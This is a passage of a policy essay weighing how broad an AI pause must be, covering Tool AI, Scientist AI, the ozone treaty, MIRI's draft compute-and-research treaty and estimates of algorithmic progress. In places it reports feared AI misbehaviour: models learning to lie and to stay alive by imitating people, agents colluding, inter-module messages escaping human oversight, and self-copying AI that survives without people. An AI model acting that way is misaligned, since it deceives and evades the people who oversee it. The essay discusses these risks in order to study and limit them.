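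Byrnes is more convincing about the politics. Researchers who want to replace language models can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too, and he says many already describe their work using words like "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they mostly believe this description. A campaign that attacks language models by name could therefore end up supporting the research he fears most.

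### Tools instead of agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without supervision), generality (how many kinds of task they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He proposes to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, so that people will instead build controllable systems that fall short of this, which he calls "Tool AI".

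A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo plays Go better than anyone but does nothing else. A driverless car acts by itself, but only within one task. A very capable general system might only answer questions. Aguirre thinks systems with two of these three properties need more care than systems with one. He would make developers of systems with all three pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove carelessness. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only ordinary liability.

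None of these properties depends on the technique used to build a system. Many language models would count as tools, while a world model would stop counting as one if it became general, capable and autonomous enough. The objection that other methods would continue is weak against such a rule, because Aguirre wants them to continue until they reach the same limit.

The limit is hard to place, however. Aguirre admits that improving one property tends to improve the others, and that developers may struggle to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. In March 2025 he gave advanced coding assistants as an example of tools. Products still called coding assistants have since become much more autonomous.

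Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals. Its world model would generate theories about what caused the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose the system gives one theory about a drug an 80% chance of being right and a rival theory 20%. If the first theory implies a 90% chance that the drug works and the second implies 10%, the system would put the overall chance at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74%, without having any goal of getting people to take the drug.

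The paper treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. The design removes goals and limits the AI's actions to reporting probabilities. Even a report can change events, as an election forecast can affect the vote. To avoid this, people could ask for the probability in an imagined world where the AI has no influence.

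Bengio and colleagues disagree with Christiano about imitation. They argue that people lie and try to stay alive, and that a model that imitates them may learn to do the same. The Scientist AI would therefore treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, and work out separately whether it is true. They also expect more compute to make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities. By contrast, they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

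Scientist AI is a research plan in which the team would first adapt an existing frontier language model to check other systems for danger, and only later train a Scientist AI from scratch. A moratorium on all further training would stop the first stage.

### How substitutes make a ban easier

A ban deprives users of the difference in value between the banned product and the next best thing. If a hospital gets 100 units of value from a language model and could get 70 from specialised programs, a ban deprives it of 30. A company or country that considers breaking the ban also stands to gain 30, instead of the 100 it would gain if there were no substitute. Makers of the permitted programs also have a reason to defend the ban. Substitutes can therefore make a ban easier to pass and to keep.

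The same substitutes cause the leakage that critics complain about, so both effects have to go into the calculation. Let *V* be the value that people get from the banned class and *b* the share of it that substitutes preserve. With *D* as the danger the ban removes inside the class and *L* as the leakage rate, the ban is worthwhile when

*D*(1 − *L*) > *V*(1 − *b*)

The table uses invented numbers, with *V* = 100 and *D* = 80 in the same units.

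| Substitute | Value kept (*b*) | Leakage (*L*) | Cost of the ban | Net danger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Specialised tools | 0.7 | 0.25 | 30 | 60 |
| Near-copy of a language model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5 | 4 |

The ban's value depends on whether the substitute preserves more of the benefit than of the danger. With no substitute, the ban removes the most danger but does more harm than good, because people lose so many benefits. With specialised tools as the substitute, a quarter of the danger returns, but people lose so much less that the ban becomes worthwhile. With a near-copy, such as a text model without a transformer, the ban achieves almost nothing.

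Aguirre believes tools would preserve most of the benefit. Many of the best scientific systems are narrow and small, and he notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Under a pause on training, people would also keep the language models they already had. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation were "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later and considers this a real drawback.

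He also expects a large industry to survive, as companies put their money into smaller and more specialised products. That may satisfy chip makers and start-ups, but probably not a company that hopes to replace office workers altogether. Aguirre himself says such companies want a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and a tool that still needs a worker to run it would earn them much less of that. So *b* may be low for the companies with the most influence over AI policy.

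### Specialised models and combinations

Some tools are dangerous by themselves. The Evo genome models and protein design programs are worrying even though they are not general systems. Aguirre accepts this, and suggests stricter rules for an expert virology model even if it is narrow and passive. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write tailored propaganda. A country that exempted specialised models from a pause, as one draft treaty does, would still need rules for the few that could help kill many people.

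People can also combine tools into a more general system. According to techUK, a British trade association, the AI Security Institute's first trends report found that agents with search or coding tools are increasingly useful for parts of biological design and can automate some of it. An existing language model could read the literature, send a problem to a protein model and pass the result to a laboratory robot. Nobody would have to train a new model, and regulators who assessed each part separately would find only two narrow systems and an existing language model.

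A Scientist AI could become an agent in much the same way. Someone could write a short program that repeatedly asks it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and reports back what happened. Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the system check each question and answer, and block any whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a limit. The limit would have to account for how often people use the system. With a limit of one in a million, an agent that takes ten million actions, each with a chance of harm just below the limit, would be expected to take about ten harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical safeguards are not enough and also call for laws and treaties.

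Combinations have an advantage over a single large network because people can watch what passes between the parts. Aguirre favours them for this reason. This is Christiano's argument applied to tools, and it has the same weakness. Developers may get better results by training the parts together, and the messages between them may then stop making sense to people. Bengio and colleagues add that even narrow agents might collude.

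### The ozone treaty

Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs are neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

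Substitutes made this easier, although some did not exist yet. Spray cans could already use other propellants, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was harder. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. As substitutes arrived, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1992 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 1996, with a few exceptions such as asthma inhalers.

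The table compares CFC-12, once the usual gas in car air conditioners, with three later gases. The warming figures come from the IPCC's 2007 assessment where available.

| Gas | Ozone damage per tonne (CFC-12 = 1) | Warming per tonne over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Under 5 |

Tonne for tonne, replacing CFC-12 with HCFC-22 gives a leakage rate of 0.055 for ozone damage. HFC-134a does no damage to the ozone layer and has a leakage rate of 1,430/10,900, or about 0.13, for warming. The replacements were strong greenhouse gases, but CFC-12 was far stronger, so the switch also helped the climate. Growth in use could undo that gain. If the world used eight times as much HFC-134a as it had used CFC-12, the HFC-134a would cause more warming than the CFC-12 had. In 2009 Guus Velders and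 colleagues projected that, without restrictions, HFC emissions in 2050 would have 9 to 19% of the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions.

Governments brought the replacements into the treaty one group at a time. They added HCFCs in 1992. In 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, they agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s. This took so long partly because HFCs don't harm ozone, and many governments thought they belonged in a climate treaty. Adding a new group of gases is also slow because it needs an amendment that each country has to ratify, while countries can jointly tighten limits on gases already in the treaty fairly quickly. HFO-1234yf has since replaced HFC-134a in many new cars, and scientists are now studying a long-lasting acid that the newer gas leaves in water.

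A pause that named one AI technique would have the same weakness as a treaty that lists gases. Replacements would remain legal until governments added them, but the original rule could still do a lot of good in the meantime. The ozone case also supports Aguirre's claim that a restriction can lead companies to develop substitutes, since DuPont resumed its search for them when it expected a market. Announcing a pause on general agents might lead to better tools in the same way, by making developers expect a market for them.

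The comparison with refrigerants fails where usefulness and danger are hard to separate. Chemists could remove chlorine and keep the cooling because chlorine is not what makes a refrigerator cold. But customers want AI that can plan and act across many fields, and that same ability makes people fear losing control of it. Aguirre and Bengio are in effect betting that developers can remove autonomy or goals in the same way, but neither has yet shown this for a system as useful as the best language models.

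Chemists could also estimate a new gas's effect on ozone from its composition and lifetime before factories made much of it, while AI developers often discover what a model can do after training it. HFCs did their damage slowly enough that a 29-year delay in restricting them was tolerable. If Byrnes is right about a gap of two years or less, governments could not wait for the new method to prove dangerous before restricting it.

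Cheating on the ozone treaty leaves traces in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen when they should have been falling, and a year later researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then dropped again. A large AI data centre also leaves evidence, in its chip purchases and electricity use, but a few researchers working with gaming graphics cards would not leave such evidence.

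## Closing the gaps with compute limits and research limits

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, published a draft treaty meant to prevent the building of superintelligence by any method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model, whatever the technique, and would also limit research into better techniques. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

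A compute limit covers any method that needs a lot of computing power, and the research limit is meant to cover methods that don't. MIRI's draft is therefore a good test of whether a pause can be broad enough to keep developers from switching to other AI methods, and of what the drawbacks would be.

### The draft agreement

Under the draft agreement, member countries would promise not to build superintelligence "by any means". Nobody knows which step would produce it, so the draft sets its limits well short of that point.

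| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it at the site, and it may use only approved methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

"Training" includes any process that sets a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This would cover game-playing agents and programs produced by simulated evolution as well as language models.

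Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full theoretical speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 and five years to reach 10^24. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore complete small training runs, but rarely a forbidden one.

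The list of approved methods would apply to runs above 10^22 FLOP. Developers would hand over their code and data before starting, and inspectors would check every technique against the list. A new technique would be illegal at that scale until the coalition's technical body accepted it, so developers could not avoid the restriction by swapping the transformer for another network. A list of forbidden techniques would not cover techniques invented later.

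The research limits cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and better design and manufacturing of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Scher and colleagues want the option of adding other approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI, mapping the brain's wiring, and the hand-written rules of early AI.

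In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the thresholds or the research limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. This is far faster than under the ozone treaty, where each new group of gases needed an amendment that countries had to ratify.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Work on single applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, could also continue. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto an exemption. Evo 2, a genome model trained with roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have needed an exemption.

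### Three reasons for limiting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and give three reasons for making an exception.

Steady improvement in methods makes compute limits harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so does the size of the clusters inspectors have to look for. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

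Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The reduction may be much greater in large models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. A jump of this kind might come with little warning.

The remaining reason is that something other than deep learning might succeed. Such methods would probably need far less computing power, and Scher and colleagues admit that "the agreement would not be robust to their success". They also warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers to invent approaches that fall outside its definition. They therefore accept much of the substitution objection and treat it as a reason for a broader rule.

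The rule may still act too late. The article on research mentions other kinds of AI, but the commentary treats them mostly as possible later additions. Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look irrelevant until about two years, or even less, before it becomes superintelligent. He guesses that training it from scratch would take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below every threshold in the draft. If he is right, the technical body would have to restrict a line of research while most experts still thought it would fail.

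### Thresholds in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compared eight proposals for an international agreement and found compute thresholds in only four. These were MIRI's proposal; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues; a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and one by Anthony Aguirre, which otherwise defines its limit by autonomy, generality and intelligence.

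| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on a cluster's speed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

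The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals but legal with a licence under the others. A cluster running at Miotti's speed limit would need just over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at Aguirre's would need 116 days. All four proposals count operations regardless of technique, so a company that moved to world models would face the same limits if it needed as much compute as before.

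A low threshold covers more methods but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually spot their cooling equipment. A thousand can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container.

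At 40% of their theoretical speed, a thousand hidden H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, and the hundred in the container would reach it in under ten months. The thousand chips would take about eight years to reach 10^26. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could therefore break MIRI's ban. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They add that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

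### How long a compute limit lasts

Suppose an ability takes *C* FLOP to train today, the legal limit is *T*, and better methods divide the compute needed by *r* every year. The ability comes within the limit after

years = log(*C*/*T*) / log(*r*)

If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, *C*/*T* is 100. The table also shows when the ability would need only 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored H100s could perform in a few weeks.

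| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20× | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The limit alone would hold for a one-year pause even at the fastest rate, and for almost ten years at the slowest.

The 3× figure comes from a study of language models between 2012 and 2023 that looked only at pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three to four a year.

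The figure of 60× comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten tests. For each score, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The results ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. Their average, using weights he chose himself, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×, and their median was 16×. His overall guess for the following year was only 20×, with an 80% chance of between 2× and 200×.

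A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, and that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, but agreed that 3× was too low. As a check, Scher compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better, and had taken about a tenth of the compute.

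Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. They can catch up partly by training a small model on a large one's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Developers can't copy an ability that no model has yet, so the 60× row is most relevant to abilities that existed before the pause. It is probably too pessimistic about the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent.

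Epoch AI's Anson Ho puts the overall rate of algorithmic progress at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and says his answer might change from day to day. Good data are scarce because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. Ho also thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training data.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate in the table. He studied a public contest to train a small language model (about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019) to a fixed standard as fast as possible. With the data and model size held constant, methods had improved by only about 1.6× a year since 2019. Counting better data and better use of it raised the rate to about 2.2× a year.

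Gundlach's contest leaves out improvements that mainly help large models, which made up most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A compute limit would probably slow these improvements, and so remain effective for longer than the faster rates suggest. Better data may be an exception, since companies can keep improving their training data without using more compute.

All these rates come from years when companies were free to do research and were buying many more chips. MIRI's proposed research limits are meant to lower these rates. Byrnes claims that limits on scale speed up the search for new methods, which could raise them, but the evidence for this is mixed.

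### Losing the option to pause

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Chip smuggling, for instance, is hard to reverse, but governments could still overcome a refusal to allow inspections. Barnett also worked on the draft agreement, so the paper is more an explanation of MIRI's approach than an independent check on it.

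Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued improvement in training methods
- new kinds of AI, or models that gain much more from extra computing per answer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without people

He calls a completely new kind of AI "more speculative" than the continued improvement of existing methods. But if such an AI needed dramatically less compute, it could make training thresholds obsolete, and governments could not uninvent it. Somebody might then train a dangerous model on hardware that inspectors weren't monitoring. A country also has no reliable way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model.

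A leakage rate doesn't capture the effect that a single discovery could have. Suppose a narrow pause on language models diverts a little effort into other methods, and a researcher working on one of them finds a much cheaper way to build general AI. The pause might still have reduced danger while it lasted, but it would also have made a later, broader pause much harder, perhaps impossible. A government adopting a narrow pause as a first step would have to weigh that risk, even if it thought the breakthrough unlikely.

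Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if they start early. When a dangerous ability needs a hundred times the permitted compute, a compute limit lasts just over a year even if the compute needed falls 60-fold each year. His estimate fits a government that waits until the ability needs only ten times the permitted compute, since the limit then lasts under seven months at that rate.

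A delay would also give AI systems time to take over the research. Rules that track human researchers would then be much less useful, as Barnett points out. MIRI's draft assumed that the models of August 2025 could not speed up AI research much, so it left people free to run them. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was saying that AI was already helping to build its successors, so an agreement signed now might also have to control how people use existing models.

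### What breadth costs

The most obvious drawback of a pause is losing the good that better general models would have done. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 letter, warned that a government halt would delay advances in drug development, medical diagnosis, education and legal services. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that work on particular applications could continue. This would preserve much of the good, but not all of it. If governments had adopted the draft when MIRI published it, nobody would have trained the models that proved VP ≠ VNP a year later.

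Brookings also doubted that any American government body had clear legal authority to impose such a halt. Congress could pass a law, but a company that had obtained its data legally could argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave it a right to train on that data. Brookings called this a good argument, though no court had tested it.

MIRI's proposal is more vulnerable to that argument than a pause on training alone, because it would also ban publishing or teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. But they acknowledge that the constitutional question remains open. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

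Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would drive research into secrecy or into countries with weaker rules. Illegal laboratories could rent computers abroad without moving their staff, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to leave. She also expected safety research to suffer, because it would be confined to older models and because it often also improves a model's abilities. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved and more useful.

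MIRI would counter secrecy by seeking worldwide membership and denying AI chips to countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues also expect most researchers to obey the law, and they would offer asylum to people who report secret projects. These measures would make a large secret project risky, because it would need many staff and chips. They would be less effective against a handful of people with an unusual idea. For safety research, the draft offers exemptions for testing, but it would still restrict a new safety method that also made general models much more capable.

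Scientists would face considerable intrusion. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think researchers who broke the rules might need to face severe penalties. They also suggest exploring whether deliberate attempts to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity.

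They also propose gentler methods. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and governments could pay AI researchers in the same way. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA. That is encouraging, although the biologists gave up a few experiments for a limited time rather than the main aim of a whole industry.

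More broadly, Belrose feared that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that others could misuse their monitoring system, but they think the current course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give enormous power to between one and ten people. That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but Scher and colleagues are also asking those who think it is far off to accept real surveillance now in return for protection against a remote danger.

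### Checking ideas instead of chips

Brookings thought a violation would be almost impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because computing power is easy to get and has many legal uses. This was too pessimistic for very large training runs, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a data centre with tens of thousands of them is conspicuous. The objection is much stronger against research limits, because a good idea may need no special equipment until somebody tries it at scale, and its inventor can easily take it to another country.

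Encryption, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of controls on research, is a discouraging precedent. Until 1996, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP still spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and in 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book. The rules probably slowed commercial use, but they did not keep the method secret.

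MIRI's partial answer is that there are fairly few people to watch. The leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to building the best models, and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. But Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Barnett adds that a state could hide such work in a classified programme, and its rivals could not easily confirm that no such programme existed.

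The other answer is to look for the results of research when someone tries to scale them up. An unapproved method that an inspector finds in the code for a monitored run is evidence of forbidden research. This should work fairly well for an idea like the transformer, whose value became clear with scale. But inspectors would never see an idea that produced dangerous AI with less than 10^22 FLOP.

### Middle courses

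Governments could make a compute limit less restrictive by applying it only to general-purpose models, as California's SB 53 does with its reporting duties. Weather and genome models would then be exempt automatically. MIRI would allow similar work too, but developers would have to request an exemption, which either the United States or China could veto.

The automatic exemption would have to exclude fields where a specialised model could help kill many people. President Biden's order on AI used a lower reporting threshold for biology, and a pause could also set a lower threshold there. Companies might also describe a general model as a specialised one. Regulators could check the training data and intended tasks in advance, which is easier than predicting exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

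Officials could also be required to review the limit at fixed intervals. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and have the power to change the limit quickly. They point out that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's compute threshold without full approval by Parliament. The panel could use broad tests of ability to choose the new limit. If a new model matched an older one on these tests using a third of the compute, the panel would have a reason to cut the limit to a third.

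The safe interval between reviews depends on how far below the danger level the limit starts. Suppose a dangerous ability initially needs *M* times the permitted compute, and officials review the limit every *t* years. The limit will stay below the danger level until the next review as long as progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of less than *M*^(1/*t*) per year.

| Review every | Fastest yearly progress a hundredfold margin can withstand |
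|---|---|
| Year | 100× |
| Two years | 10× |
| Four years | 3.2× |

With a hundredfold margin, a yearly review would be frequent enough at any of the rates in the earlier table. A review every two years would be slightly too slow if Ho's guess of 10× is a little low. The FRONTIER Act's two-yearly review, which could only raise the threshold, suits a reporting law better than a pause.

Reviewing the compute limit would not help against a method that needs hardly any compute, so officials would have to review the scope of the pause as well. They could allow the research but require laboratories to report any method that matched existing models with, say, a tenth of the usual compute. MIRI's category of supervised research works roughly this way. A reporting rule would restrict scientists much less than a ban and might give governments some warning, but anyone running a secret project would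 ignore it.

Governments could also prepare for a broad pause without starting one. Barnett recommends recording where AI chips are, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to check what chips are doing, requiring companies to report new abilities, and opening talks between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building between countries. These steps would cost far less than a halt and would work for any method that needs many chips.

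How broad a pause must be depends largely on how long it must last. A government that wants one year to study advanced models could probably rely on a compute limit with a hundredfold margin and leave research alone. A government that wants to hold back superintelligence for decades would have to lower the limit repeatedly and also restrict research. Even then, the pause could fail if someone found a method that needs only a few ordinary computers.
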